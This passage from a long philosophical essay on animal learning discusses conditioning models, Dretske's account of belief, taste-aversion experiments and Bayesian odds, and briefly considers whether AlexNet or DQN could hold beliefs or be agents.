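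The Kalman filter, which engineers use to track moving objects from noisy measurements, shows when a constant rate is the right one. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* applies it to conditioning, treating the animal as following a distribution of rewards that changes over time. The standard derivation, as *A simple model for learning in volatile environments* explains, starts from the assumption that the true association wanders at random but at a known, constant speed. Each observation then makes the learner more certain, and each interval between observations makes her less certain, because the truth may have moved. In the long run the two effects balance and the learning rate stops changing. If q is the variance of the movement between observations and r is the variance of the noise, the rate K settles where

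K² / (1 − K) = q / r

For a rate of 0.2, the left side is 0.04/0.8, or 0.05. So 0.2 is the correct long-run rate if the variance of the movement is a twentieth of the variance of the noise. If the world moves faster, the rate should be higher, and if the observations are noisier, it should be lower. (The filter is exact only for quantities with bell-shaped noise, such as the amount of food in a tray, so for shocks that either come or don't it is an approximation.)

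The recency bias that López and colleagues found may therefore have been reasonable for participants who had no reason to expect a stable disease. Giving later patients more weight is an error if the patients come in an arbitrary order, but if the disease may have changed between the first block and the second, the later patients are better evidence about the next one.

A rat with a constant learning rate isn't necessarily responding to how changeable its surroundings are. Natural selection might have set the rate to suit the places where rats usually live, so that an individual rat would learn at a sensible speed without representing change at all. The better test is whether the rate varies in the right way. *A simple model for learning in volatile environments* points out that learning rates should rise and fall with the speed of change. An animal whose rate rose when outcomes became unstable,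 and fell when they merely became noisier, would show a sensitivity to evidence that a constant rate could not produce. Kakade and Dayan proposed a related model in which stimuli compete to predict a reward according to how reliable each seems to be.

Even with an adjustable rate, the learner responds to every change by revising one number. Courville, Daw and colleagues suggest in *Model Uncertainty in Classical Conditioning* that animals may also be uncertain about the structure of their situation, including which events depend on which, and may average over several possible structures. In latent-cause models, which grew out of this approach, the learner treats the tone and the shock as effects of a hidden state. When the shocks stop, she can lower her estimate of how likely shocks are in that state or conclude that a new state has begun.

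The second conclusion can become reasonable very quickly. After 100 pairings, three omissions in a row have a probability of about 1 in 182,000 if the chance of a shock is fixed and the statistician began with a uniform prior. If a new state has taken over, and she knows nothing about the chance of a shock in it, the probability is 1 in 4. So even if she had thought there was only one chance in a thousand of a change just then, the odds that one has occurred are now better than 45 to 1. Her expectation of a shock should fall sharply, while her estimate for the old state stays where it was. If something later suggests that the old state has returned, she should expect shocks again without relearning anything. This is one explanation of why animals respond again after a rest and why retraining is so fast. On this account, the same process of weighing evidence can produce abrupt or gradual change,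 depending on what the learner already thought possible.

### Whether "rational" and "associative" are rivals

All this makes it harder to know what people are denying when they call an animal's learning associative rather than rational. Papineau and Heyes think psychologists should give up the contrast, and they use an experiment on imitation to show why.

In 1998 Akins and Zentall let untrained Japanese quail watch another quail push a lever down, either with its beak or with its feet. Some of the observers saw the demonstrator get food for this, and the rest saw it get nothing. When the observers got access to the lever, those that had seen a rewarded demonstrator tended to copy its method. The others showed no sign of imitation.

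One possible explanation is that the birds wanted food and believed that doing the same thing would bring it. At first sight, conditioning can't explain the result. Instrumental conditioning works on an animal's own actions and rewards, and the observer had not yet acted or been rewarded. Pavlovian conditioning could link the sight of pecking with the sight of another bird eating, but not the observer's own pecking with food. Blind copying would not explain why quail copy only the successful birds.

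But Papineau and Heyes still offer an associative explanation. Quail are social and often eat while they watch others eat, so the sight of another bird feeding may have become rewarding. A quail may also feel a slight urge to peck when it sees another bird pecking. If the demonstrator then eats, the sight gives the observer a small reward that strengthens the urge it has just felt, but if the demonstrator gets nothing, the urge stays weak. This explanation does not require the observer to expect any food for itself.

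They suggest an experiment to separate the two explanations. Hungry quail would watch pecking produce one food and stepping produce another that looks different but is equally tasty. The quail would then eat as much as they wanted of one food before being given the lever. If they have acquired only an urge, being full of one food should not affect which method they use. If they believe that pecking produces the food they are tired of, they should peck less.

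Papineau and Heyes argue that even if the quail did peck less, this would not show that the birds were rational as opposed to associative. The result would rule out one associative theory, but the birds might still have associated each action with its outcome. In a model by Anthony Dickinson, an animal's motivational system can suppress an action through its link to a food that the animal no longer wants.

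Papineau and Heyes then consider what "rational" could mean. If it means using states that represent the world, the quail with the action-outcome association seems to qualify. If it means being able to draw any inference from what one knows, no quail qualifies, and people may not either. They want psychologists to ask which inferences a particular animal can make. An animal with only a Pavlovian link between another bird's pecking and food has, in a sense, the information that pecking leads to food. But it can't use this information to guide its own pecking, a specific limitation that an experiment could reveal.

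This is a good reason to distrust the two labels, but the disagreement about links and propositions is still substantive. Gawronski's participants had to use a negative attitude in a way that summing does not allow, and De Houwer's doctor had to distinguish a cause from an effect. These are the kind of specific abilities that Papineau and Heyes ask about. The question about evidence also remains, because two animals might both represent that a tone predicts a shock while only one could discount pairings caused by a faulty switch.

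De Houwer and Hughes come to a similar view by redefining associative learning. They use the term for the effect of paired events on behaviour and leave open what produces that effect. The cause might be a growing link, or it might be a proposition, such as that the tone predicts the shock, which the learner reaches by something like problem solving. They add that a model built from associations could encode how events are related, and would then count as propositional.

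The propositional theory is awkward to test. Rational learning supports it, since propositions allow inference, but its proponents hold that irrational learning does not count against it, because people can automatically recall a proposition they no longer accept. A woman who still flinches at a tone after the experimenter has removed the electrodes may be responding to a link that argument can't change, or she may be briefly recalling something she used to believe.

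## Whether conditioning can produce a belief

Both descriptions of the woman who flinches distinguish a link from a belief. The American philosopher Fred Dretske thought that an animal gets a belief by forming the right kind of link. If the account in his *Explaining Behavior* (1988) is correct, a conditioned rat believes something because of its training.

### Two ways to explain a movement

Dretske began with a worry about how the content of a thought can explain behavior. A man walks to the kitchen because he wants a drink and thinks there is beer in the fridge. But nerve impulses make his muscles contract, and a physiologist might one day trace them all, which seems to leave the content of his thought with nothing to explain.

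Dretske's answer was that "Why did he do that?" can be a question about two different causes. *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) illustrates this with a friend's garage door that opens whenever the day gets warm. The triggering cause is the heat, which bends a metal strip in a thermostat, closing a circuit and starting the motor. Someone who understood the circuit might still wonder why the thermostat controls the garage door and not the furnace. The structuring cause explains why the system is set up so that this internal event produces this movement. In this case, it may be that the friend wanted to let the dog out in hot weather.

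Dretske thought that beliefs explain behaviour by helping to explain how the brain came to be set up as it is. To show this without assuming a mind at the start, he used the idea of indication. One thing indicates another if the two are reliably correlated. A wide fifth ring in a tree trunk indicates that the tree grew quickly in its fifth year, whether or not anyone looks at it. In a dry region, the ring also indicates that a lot of rain fell that year. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, points out that Dretske's notion of indication is very strict, since it requires that, given fixed background conditions, the sign never occurs without the thing it indicates.

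An indicator therefore can't be wrong in the way a belief can. Dretske's solution was that a state represents whatever it has the *function* of indicating, since anything with a function can fail to perform it. The strip in a thermostat has the function of indicating temperature because an engineer used it for that. Dretske thought that an animal's internal states get their functions from learning, without anyone assigning them.

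### The rat and the light

Suppose a rat gets food by pressing a lever, but only while a light is on. From the beginning, some state of the rat's visual system indicates the light, but this state doesn't make the rat press. Eventually the rat happens to press while the light is on, and gets food. With repetition, the visual state gradually comes to cause pressing.

The light triggers each press. The structuring cause lies in the training, during which the visual state gained control of the movement because it indicated the light. A state that indicated something unrelated to the food would not have gained that control. In Dretske's terms, training recruited the visual state. His definition of representation, slightly simplified, is this:

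An inner state C represents F if and only if C came to cause some movement because C indicated F.

Dretske then counted C as a belief, or at least a "proto-belief", because he thought of beliefs as maps that an animal uses to steer. He identified the rat's desire for food with its tendency to form such connections when a movement brings food.

On this view, learning slowly by repetition does not show that the result is merely a habit. A state that took three hundred trials to form can still be a belief, because the learning history gives the state its content. One trial would also be enough if it connected the state to the movement for the same reason.

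Dretske did require some kind of learning. He discussed the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. The plant must have some internal state that tracks the season and causes the change, but he didn't want to credit it with thoughts. Daniel Dennett asked why, if learning can establish a connection that counts, evolution or an engineer couldn't. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, says a simple answer is that plants and thermostats would then qualify, but he finds it unsatisfying. He suggests it might help to require some independence from the information that went into a system's initial design.

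Even if Dretske is right, the belief he attributes to the rat, C, represents only that the light is on. The rat needed many trials to learn that pressing produces food while the light is on, and C doesn't represent that. If the experimenter disconnects the feeder, C is still accurate, although pressing is now useless. Papineau and Heyes went further in describing the pecking bird, because they thought the change produced by learning could itself carry the information that pecking leads to food. One could accept Dretske's account of C and still doubt that the rat believes anything about what the light predicts, which is the belief the trials would be evidence for.

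### Sea slugs and butterflies

Lockery and Stich asked whether nervous systems work as Dretske's account requires. In 1989 physiologists knew little about how reward changes the brain, so Lockery and Stich turned to Pavlovian conditioning. They argued that Dretske's kind of explanation also applies there, since the state that gains control over behaviour is the one that indicates the relevant cue.

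The best evidence came from *Aplysia*, a sea slug that withdraws its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. More than twenty sensory neurons respond to touch on different parts of the siphon, and they connect directly to the motor neurons that withdraw the gill. When experimenters paired activity in one sensory neuron with a shock to the tail, that neuron afterwards produced a stronger withdrawal, but another sensory neuron that they had not paired with the shock did not.

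This is very close to what Dretske described. One difference is that the connections already existed and only became stronger, whereas the friend had to wire the thermostat to the door. Lockery and Stich rightly say that this doesn't matter, since Dretske's account requires training to select a connection because of what the sensory state indicates, whether or not the connection is new.

They argue that the account does not capture how specific human beliefs can be. Oedipus believed that Jocasta would be a good person to marry, but not that his mother would be, though they were the same woman. A man can also believe that the stone in his wife's ring is a diamond without being able to tell diamonds from fakes. It is hard to see how indication could produce such differences, because any state that indicates the presence of Jocasta also indicates the presence of Oedipus's mother.

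The same problem arises for much simpler contents. Monarch butterflies store a foul-tasting poison from the milkweed they eat, and a bird that eats one soon learns to avoid them. In an example Lockery and Stich take from Dretske, the bird also avoids viceroy butterflies, which look like monarchs but don't taste foul. (Biologists have since found that real viceroys also taste bad to birds, but any harmless mimic would raise the same problem.) The bird may also have eaten the occasional monarch that had stored no poison. Its inner state might therefore represent monarchs, foul-tasting monarchs, or anything that looks like a monarch.

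Dretske's rule was that a state represents whatever explains its recruitment, which Lockery and Stich take to be foul-tasting monarchs in the bird's case. They object that if pressing a lever is only sometimes rewarded while a light is on, the same rule implies that the rat's state represents only the flashes on which pressing was rewarded. Yet the rat also presses during the other flashes, which look the same to it. If a state instead represents everything that triggers it, the bird is not mistaken about viceroys and could never be mistaken about anything.

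Dretske could answer the objection about the rat by pointing out that pressing was rewarded more often with the light on than with it off, so a correlation with the light in general can explain the recruitment. This answer doesn't help with the bird, because the wing pattern that both species share was also correlated with a foul taste. Nothing in the bird's history seems to determine whether the content is "monarch" or "butterfly with that pattern".

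What a bird's state represents determines what would be evidence against it. Signs that an insect is a viceroy should change the state if it represents that a monarch is present, but they are irrelevant if it represents only that a butterfly with a certain pattern is present. Until we know which it represents, we can't say whether a bird that refuses every viceroy is ignoring evidence.

Lockery and Stich still think Dretske found something useful for the study of animals. A complete description of the circuitry would not explain why one rat presses when the light comes on and its identical twin doesn't. We also need to know each rat's history and what its inner states indicated at the time.

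### How many uses a belief has

The philosopher Gareth Evans gave a different reason to deny that a conditioned rat has beliefs. He made his argument in 1981, as part of a dispute about whether speakers unconsciously know the rules of their language. *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (Wright, 1986) reports the argument in detail.

A rat that has fallen ill after eating a poisonous food will avoid that food, and we might casually say that it believes the food is poisonous. A person with that belief could also avoid the food, but they might instead eat a little more of it each day to build up resistance, eat enough to get out of an unwelcome obligation, or use it to poison their family. Evans describes such a belief as "at the service of" indefinitely many projects. The rat's aversion only helps it avoid distress, so saying that the rat believes the food is poisonous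 adds nothing to saying that the food once made it ill and it now stays away. Rats can learn this aversion remarkably quickly, but the argument doesn't depend on how quickly they learn it.

Wright describes behavior that might change our minds about whether the rat has a belief. The rat could move the food to where an aggressor usually eats, keep its young away from the food, and put some in the experimenter's tea.

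Evans was probably wrong that the rat shows its aversion in only one way. Behaviorist Book Club's *Rat defensive behavior* summarises a 1979 experiment in which Wilkie and colleagues gave rats a drink that later made them sick. When the rats next had access to the spout, they buried it in bedding, but left spouts of plain water alone. Still, burying the spout is another way of dealing with something unpleasant, and it may be a built-in response. Evans's argument requires only that the rat have no desire that would lead it to use what it has learned for anything else.

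John Campbell objected that some human knowledge, such as knowledge of the plot of *Bleak House*, also seems to have few uses. Wright replied that what people do with such knowledge still varies with their other beliefs and desires. They might use it to pass an exam, for example, or to spoil the ending for a friend.

Ludwig raises a similar problem for Dretske, which is that the same belief can lead to different actions. If I think you have insulted me, I may insult you back, hit you, plot to embarrass you in public or, if I am timid, do nothing. On Dretske's account, a state's content explains why it causes the movement that training recruited it to cause. But if the same state causes a different movement next week, its old training doesn't explain that movement. Dretske could say that training recruits the state for a flexible role, in which its effects depend on the animal's other beliefs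 and desires. Ludwig doubts that simple reinforcement could do this, because it works by connecting a state to the particular movement that brought the reward.

The best reply for Dretske is to lower the standard for having a reason to a minimal one, in keeping with the title of his chapter in *Rational Animals?*, *Minimal rationality* (2006). Susan Hurley, who edited that collection with Matthew Nudds, defends such a standard in *Making sense of animals*. She argues that animals can have reasons for action that are tied to a particular context, which she calls "islands of practical rationality". On her view, the animal must be capable of making mistakes, and its reasons must have some connection to one another, but it need not be able to combine everything it knows in inference, an ability that philosophers call inferential promiscuity.

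On this view, Evans described a creature with many uses for its beliefs, and the rat differs only in having fewer uses for its own. Suppose an experimenter trains the rat to press the lever for food when the light is on, and then to turn a wheel for water when the same light is on. The state that represents the light would now help the rat get water as well as food. With more training, the state could have more uses, and there would be no obvious number of uses at which it became a belief.

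I think this reply answers only part of Evans's argument. The rat needs separate training for each use of the light, but the tenant who read about the lead emptied her kettle even though she had never been rewarded for emptying one. She could put her belief to a new use because of its content, and recruitment by reward doesn't explain how she could do that. So Dretske gives good reason to think that repeated training can produce a state with content, but a state that produces only the responses training attached it to falls short of what Evans meant by belief. Experiments can test whether a rat can put what it has learned to an untrained use.

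### Whether old training can explain a new action

Ludwig also objects that the rat's inner state gets its content only once the state has come to cause pressing, so having that content can't be what made it cause pressing. The state's earlier correlation with the light did that. Dretske replied that when we mention the content, we point to that earlier correlation. Ludwig asks why we shouldn't then just mention the correlation. Dretske's reply may save the explanation of the rat's habit, but it makes the content a label for the cause rather than the cause itself, whereas he had set out to show that what we think makes a difference to what we do.

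Ludwig also asks us to imagine a person who has existed for five minutes. We would readily explain her actions by her reasons, though she has no history of training. Dretske would have to say that she has no beliefs yet. Butlin likewise accepts that "swampman", an exact copy of a living adult that appears in a swamp by chance, would not yet be an agent.

### What follows for machines that learn

If belief depends on a history of learning, machines with such a history should qualify. Butlin applies Dretske's conditions to AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories. For each training picture, the network assigns a probability to each category, and the training procedure compares this output with the correct label and slightly adjusts the strengths of the network's connections. After many pictures, some internal pattern is correlated with pandas and causes the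 network to assign a high probability to "panda". Training preserved this effect because of the correlation. The same thing happened to the rat's visual state, so on Dretske's account AlexNet should believe, at least minimally, that it has a picture of a panda.

Dretske resisted such conclusions. In 1993 he argued that intelligence can't be artificial, because genuine intelligence has to come from learning and nothing artificial does. Butlin finds this surprising, since *Explaining Behavior* had discussed learning in networks of this kind. Dretske's argument also describes AlexNet poorly, because its engineers designed the learning procedure but training set its connections.

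A better objection might start from the fact that people supplied the labels. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Robot Intentionality III* quotes Dretske's rule that a recipe for thought can't include anyone's interpretations as ingredients, which would be "like making candy out of candy". The output "panda" depends on people for its meaning, but the internal pattern correlates with pictures of pandas whether or not anyone interprets it. A label can also serve as feedback, just as a food pellet from an experimenter does.

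Butlin instead thinks Dretske's conditions are too weak, because they count AlexNet as an agent and he thinks it isn't one. AlexNet's output for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, so it can't learn to do one thing for the sake of another. He contrasts it with DQN, which learned to play Atari games by trial and error. An early move in a game may score nothing but make it possible to score later, and DQN's learning rule gives the move credit for those later points. Butlin thinks an agent's learning must be sensitive to such consequences. He concludes that language models trained only to predict the next word are not agents, though a chatbot that chose its words for their effect on the rest of the conversation could be.

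Butlin's extra condition is about action, and meeting it wouldn't be enough for belief on Evans's account. AlexNet uses its panda pattern only to raise the probability of one label, and it has no desires that could give the pattern another use. DQN can use what it learns in more ways, but its training on each game serves only to raise its score in that game, and it loses its ability to play one game when engineers train it on the next.

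## Learning in one trial without weighing evidence

AlexNet and DQN learned through a very large number of small corrections, but the Rescorla-Wagner rule doesn't require corrections to be small. With a learning rate of 1, it removes the whole prediction error on every trial. A rat that learned this way would fully expect a shock after one pairing of tone and shock. Even after a hundred pairings, it would stop expecting the shock after a single tone without one, because it would always expect whatever happened last time.

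No animal could learn faster than this rat, but it would judge evidence worse than a slower rat would, unless its surroundings changed completely from trial to trial. The two rats differ only in the number that sets how fast they learn, so anyone who doubts that the slow rat has a belief should also doubt that the fast one does.

Real animals that learn in one trial often retain what they learned for much longer. The rule can allow for this if the learning rate is high when the outcome occurs and low when it doesn't. The learning would then last, but it still wouldn't involve comparing hypotheses.

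### Guthrie's theory

Edwin Guthrie, a psychologist at the University of Washington in the first half of the twentieth century, thought that all learning takes only one trial. On his theory, if an animal makes a movement once while certain stimuli are present, those stimuli will tend to bring on the same movement when they return, even if the movement was not rewarded.

Guthrie thought learning looks gradual only because most behaviour depends on many such links. Waving goodbye, for instance, involves dozens of muscle movements, and an animal meets slightly different stimuli each time it returns to a place.

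William Estes later developed these ideas into a statistical theory. Suppose a situation contains 100 small stimuli, and a rat notices a random 30 of them on each trial. Each stimulus it notices becomes fully linked to freezing at once. After one trial, 30 stimuli have links. On the second trial, about 30% of the remaining 70 gain one, bringing the total to about 51, and after the third trial the total is about 66. If the rat's chance of freezing equals the share of stimuli with links, its learning curve matches the one that the Rescorla-Wagner rule gives for a learning rate of 0.3, even though no link ever has an intermediate strength.

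So a smooth learning curve can hide sudden changes within a single animal, just as a group average can hide sudden changes in individuals. If one-trial learning were a sign of belief, the rat in this example would have acquired thirty beliefs on its first trial, through a process that does not depend on what the shock was evidence for.

Guthrie's best-known evidence came from an experiment he published with George Horton in 1946. They put cats, one at a time, in a transparent box with a pole in the middle. Rubbing against the pole tripped a latch that let the cat leave. The cats rubbed in the same way time after time, and Guthrie and Horton concluded that each was repeating the last thing it had done before the box opened.

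Garcia (1981), in *Tilting at the Paper Mills of Academe*, points out that Guthrie and Horton had no control group. In 1979, Moore and Stuttard put cats in a transparent box where rubbing the pole brought neither escape nor any other reward, and the cats rubbed it anyway. Cats greet people by rubbing against their legs, and they will rub against a pole instead. Guthrie and Horton's cats may therefore have learned very little in the box. Being let out may have made them rub more often, but Guthrie and Horton had no baseline to show this.

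### Illness and taste

Guthrie's theory implies that an animal can link a movement to any stimulus present at the time. John Garcia's research on radiation in the 1950s led to experiments that made this hard to believe. *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* (Domjan, 2015) reports that rats exposed to low doses of radiation drank less, but only in the radiation chamber, where their bottles were plastic. They drank normally from the glass bottles in their home cages. Garcia and his colleagues suspected that the plastic gave the water a slight taste, so they added saccharin to make the taste obvious, and the rats then drank much less.

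Garcia and Koelling (1966) reported the famous experiment in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*. Thirsty rats licked a spout that delivered sweet water, and their licks also set off a light and a noise. Some of the rats then became ill from X-rays or a lithium injection, while others got shocks to their feet. After several trials, Garcia and Koelling tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The rats that had been ill avoided the sweet taste much more than the light and noise, and the shocked rats did the reverse.

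A general tendency to learn more easily about tastes can't explain the reversal, because the shocked rats should then have avoided the taste too. The standard Rescorla-Wagner rule can't explain it either. Under that rule, when two cues come together, the one with the higher α (the cue's part of the learning rate) gains more strength, whatever the outcome is. But the ill rats would need a higher α for the taste, and the shocked rats a higher α for the light and noise. To fit both results, a modeller has to give each combination of cue and outcome its own learning rate.

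The aversion can also form when the illness comes long after the taste. In another experiment from 1966, Garcia, Ervin and Koelling gave rats sweet water and later injected them with a drug that made them ill. Delays of up to half an hour had little effect on the aversion. Spector (2019), in *A Tribute to James C. Smith in Celebration of His 90th Birthday*, describes a test of longer delays that Smith and Roll published in 1967. Their rats drank saccharin solution for 20 minutes and received a single dose of X-rays between half an hour and 12 hours later. The next day the rats could choose between saccharin and water. Even rats irradiated after 12 hours avoided the saccharin somewhat more than rats given a sham exposure, though the statistical evidence at that delay was marginal. With sugar instead of saccharin, the longest effective delay was 6 hours.

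Garcia and Koelling's rats had several trials, although authors often cite the experiment as a case of one-trial learning. According to Domjan, he and Van Miller were the first to show the same selectivity after a single trial, in 1981. The number of trials mattered because a shock makes rats temporarily wary of unfamiliar lights and noises, while illness makes them temporarily wary of unfamiliar tastes. If trials came close together, this wariness could influence which cue a rat noticed on the next trial.

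Miller and Domjan let each rat lick a spout that produced either a flash of light or the taste of saccharin. They then gave it lithium, which made it ill, a shock or a harmless injection. The next day they gave lithium to the rats that had been shocked and a shock to those that had been ill, so that these groups differed only in which event had followed the cue. On the sixth day, the rats almost completely avoided the taste if it had been followed by illness, or the light if it had been followed by a shock. Rats that had been shocked after the taste or made ill after the light showed no sign of learning.

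### One shock in an unfamiliar place

Rats and mice can also learn to fear a place after a single shock there, but not always. Michael Fanselow studied animals that were shocked within seconds of entering an unfamiliar chamber. They usually don't freeze when they return. If an animal has explored the chamber the day before, the same immediate shock does make it afraid. *Changes in Memory, Sedation, and Receptor Kinetics* gives the usual explanation, which is that the hippocampus takes several minutes to form a representation of a new place. An animal that already has one can recall it quickly and associate it with the shock.

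This is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear depends on the strength of the evidence. A rat that gets its first shock seconds after entering a chamber seems to have strong evidence that the chamber is dangerous. On Gallistel's measure of informativeness, an immediate shock should be more informative than one that comes after several minutes. Exploring the chamber safely the day before is, if anything, evidence that it is harmless, yet it makes the animal more afraid after the shock.

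But a rat that gets an immediate shock may be failing to recognise the place where it was shocked, rather than ignoring the evidence that the place is dangerous. Similarly, someone attacked as she steps into a dark house has good reason to fear that house, but if she never saw it, she may walk past it the next day without concern because she can't recognise it.

The failure to learn also depends on how strong the shock is. *Converging Evidence for One-Trial Context Fear Conditioning With an Immediate Shock* (1997) reports experiments with 208 rats in which a single two-second shock of 1 milliamp produced fear of the chamber. At half that current, the rats showed no learning by any of four measures in one experiment, and showed learning by only one of the four in another. In a later study of 120 rats, *One-trial context fear conditioning with immediate shock* (2000), an immediate shock also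 made rats fear cues associated with being carried to the chamber. This explained some, but not all, of their freezing in the chamber.

Changes in single neurons suggest how the hippocampus might store something so quickly. Some of its cells, called place cells, fire mainly when the animal is in a particular spot. Jeffrey Magee's group found that a cell can start firing at a particular spot after one long burst of electrical activity, which strengthens inputs that were active within a few seconds of the burst. Experimenters can cause the burst by passing current into the cell while a mouse runs, and the cell may then fire whenever the mouse returns to that location. The current isn't evidence of anything about the location. But even if stimulating the right cells in the tenant's brain could have made her believe there was lead in the water, that wouldn't show that she ignored the evidence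 when she read the notice.

One-trial learning doesn't require a hippocampus. Researchers give hungry pond snails (*Lymnaea stagnalis*) a single pairing of sugar with amyl acetate, a chemical that smells of pear drops. The next day the snails make feeding movements in response to the chemical alone. Harris's rats needed many trials before they began to respond to a signal for food. If fast learning were a sign of belief, we would have more reason to say that the snail believed food was coming than that the rat did.

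### Whether selective learning ignores evidence

Mandelbaum (2018), in *Troubles with Bayesianism*, uses Garcia's rats in a different argument, against the view that all mental processes approximate Bayes's theorem. He discusses cases in which animals and people fail to learn what they should. The light and noise came before the illness just as reliably as the taste did, but the rats learned little about them. Similarly, someone who feels sick after a brightly coloured drink with an odd aftertaste will avoid that taste later, but will happily drink other things of the same colour.

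A Bayesian can reply that the rats started with a strong prior, an initial assumption that food is much more likely than light to cause illness. In Garcia and Koelling's experiment, the taste, light and noise always came together, so the trials provided no evidence for blaming one rather than another, and a learner who already suspected food should have continued to suspect it. Mandelbaum concedes that innate priors could explain the result, and says that taste-aversion learning is innate if anything is.

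The reply fits Miller and Domjan's rats less well, since some of them were exposed only to the light before they became ill. But a single coincidence need not overcome a strong prior. The better test is whether animals can learn the unlikely combinations given more experience or different conditions, because enough evidence should eventually overcome a strong prior but never a prior of zero. Mandelbaum writes that rats cannot learn that a taste signals shock or that a light signals illness. However, Garcia reports that rats can learn to use a flavour to avoid a shock, although they rely more on its smell than its taste.

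Garcia also describes hawks that became ill after eating black mice and then refused both black and white mice. But when the black mouse also tasted different, the hawks retreated from the next black mouse on sight and readily ate white ones. The strange taste might have given them a reason to think that black mice were a different kind of food. The result fits badly with the simple form of error correction, in which a strong cue (here, taste) reduces what is learned about a weak one (colour).

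Haydar (2025), in *A New Foundation for Belief Updating?*, gives another defence of the rats. No reasoner has time to consider everything, so it has to select some evidence before it can weigh any. A rat looking for the cause of its nausea considers only tastes. Haydar compares this to a job candidate who doesn't study the interviewer's bookshelf to find out how the interview is going. The comparison is good up to a point. A candidate who was told that the interviewer moves a book whenever an answer impresses her would start watching the books, but it isn't clear that a rat could change what it considers so easily.

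Rats may also make this selection without having learned it from experience. Every meal has a taste and is followed by sensations in the gut, so an adult rat might have learned that tastes are the likely cause of illness. Domjan and his colleagues tested this in five-day-old pups. The pups' eyes and ears were still closed, so the researchers used the feel of a cardboard floor instead of a light. Illness made the pups avoid saccharin but not cardboard, and shock had the opposite effect. Gemberling and Domjan then found similar results in one-day-old pups. Experience before birth might still play a part, but Domjan thinks a strong genetic basis is more plausible.

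The selectivity doesn't show whether rats weigh evidence or disregard it when they form beliefs. Evolution might have given them a strong prior about the causes of illness, which can be a sensible thing to inherit, or it might simply have made them link tastes to illness quickly and lights to illness slowly. The newborn pups would behave the same way in either case.

The effect of familiarity is somewhat better evidence of weighing. If a rat eats a familiar food and a new one shortly before becoming ill, it will mostly avoid the new one, which is reasonable because the familiar food has not harmed it before. Even a little safe experience can weaken an aversion. In one experiment, rats that drank a solution twice before a single poisoning acquired a weaker aversion than rats that drank it only on the second occasion. If the aversion depended only on how strong the memory of the taste was when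 the illness came, an extra drink should not have weakened it. On one theory, rats gradually learn that a taste is safe while nothing bad happens, which would also explain why a long delay between taste and illness weakens the aversion. But a mechanism that learned less about any familiar taste could produce much of this without representing the food as safe.

### An aversion that outlasts its grounds

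Garcia quotes a case Locke described in 1690, much like that of the diner who can't face lutefisk. A man who has eaten far too much honey feels sick whenever he hears the word, although he knows exactly how this began. Garcia also cites Ilene Bernstein's work on children who acquired aversions to familiar foods during chemotherapy. Some may well have known that the drug had made them sick.

These aversions don't respond to evidence, but that doesn't show that they aren't beliefs, because people's beliefs can be stubborn too. Mandelbaum describes studies by Craig Anderson and his colleagues in which participants formed a theory about whether good firefighters like taking risks. Some read invented case histories, and others only thought about a possible connection. They tended to keep their theory even when they later saw a lot of data against it. In other experiments, people were found to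 hold on to a conclusion even after the experimenter admitted inventing the evidence for it. It would be strange to say that these people had no beliefs about the matter.

Unlike a belief, the diner's aversion affects little besides whether she eats lutefisk. Someone who thinks that good firefighters like taking risks can argue for this or use it to decide whom to hire. The diner may serve lutefisk to her guests and truthfully assure them that it is safe. Her belief that the fish is harmless explains why she does so, while her aversion explains only why she won't eat any herself. The aversion has about as few uses as the poisoned rat's aversion in Evans's argument. Saying that she also believes the fish is dangerous would attribute a contradictory belief to her without explaining anything more.

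Garcia's account of what illness does to a rat supports this. He thinks a flavour followed by shock becomes a sign of shock, whereas a flavour followed by illness becomes unpleasant in itself. How much the rats drink can't reveal the difference, but their other behaviour can. In a 1984 experiment, Miller found that rats froze when they heard a noise that had come before a shock, but gaped and wiped their chins when they tasted saccharin that had come before illness. They seemed to find the saccharin disgusting. A rat can be disgusted by a taste without representing the food as harmful, so its disgust isn't mistaken if the food turns out to be safe.

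Unlike the diner, the rat has had no reason to discount its experience, because nobody can explain to it that the X-rays made it ill. Garcia reports that animals first tested a month after their illness had an aversion as strong as ever, but they had gone that month without saccharin and so had no evidence that it was safe. A rat that refuses to drink saccharin will never get that evidence. Its persistent aversion therefore does not show that it ignores evidence, and it may expect to be ill as well as dislike the taste. To find out whether it expects illness, an experimenter would have to give it a reason to stop expecting it without letting it taste saccharin again.

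## How a single observation can work as evidence

The tenant who stopped drinking from her tap also learned from a single event. Unlike the diner's disgust, her change of mind can be too large or too small for the evidence. Probability theory gives a standard for how large the change should be, and under it one observation sometimes justifies a very large change.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

Bayes's rule, in the form that Mandelbaum gives, says that the probability of a hypothesis H given some evidence E is P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E). The last term is awkward, because P(E) depends on every way in which the evidence could have come about. It cancels if we write the rule once for H and once for not-H, and divide the first by the second:

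P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

The odds on a hypothesis after an observation are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

Suppose the tenant's credence that there is lead in the water is 0.10 when she comes home, or odds of 1 to 9. She thinks there is a 50% chance of finding such a notice if there is lead and a 1% chance if there isn't, so the likelihood ratio is 50. Her new odds are 50 to 9, and her credence rises to about 0.85. Now suppose that instead of a notice she sees a neighbour carrying bottled water upstairs. She would expect to see this on 30% of evenings if there were lead and on 20% if there weren't, a ratio of 1.5, so her credence rises only to 0.14.

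Weak evidence adds up, however:

| Neighbours seen with bottled water | Odds that there is lead | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 6.41 | 0.87 |

After about ten neighbours she is as confident as the notice would have made her. A plot of her credence would show a gradual curve for the neighbours and a jump for the notice, although she followed the same rule in both cases.

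The table assumes that the sightings are independent, meaning that if we already knew whether there was lead, one sighting would not make another more likely. This assumption fails if the corner shop is selling bottled water at half price, and ten neighbours carrying it are then not much better evidence than one.

The size of the change also depends on the learner's initial credence. If the tenant had put the chance of lead at one in a thousand, the same notice would have raised her credence to just 0.05. Gallistel's odds of 370 to 1 for a single noise and shock left out the initial credence and the probability of such a pairing if the noise did signal shocks.

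### What the learner has to know already

The notice could change the tenant's mind so much only because she already knew what to expect from notices. If a prankster in the building had been putting up a fake one every week, she should have given this one little weight.

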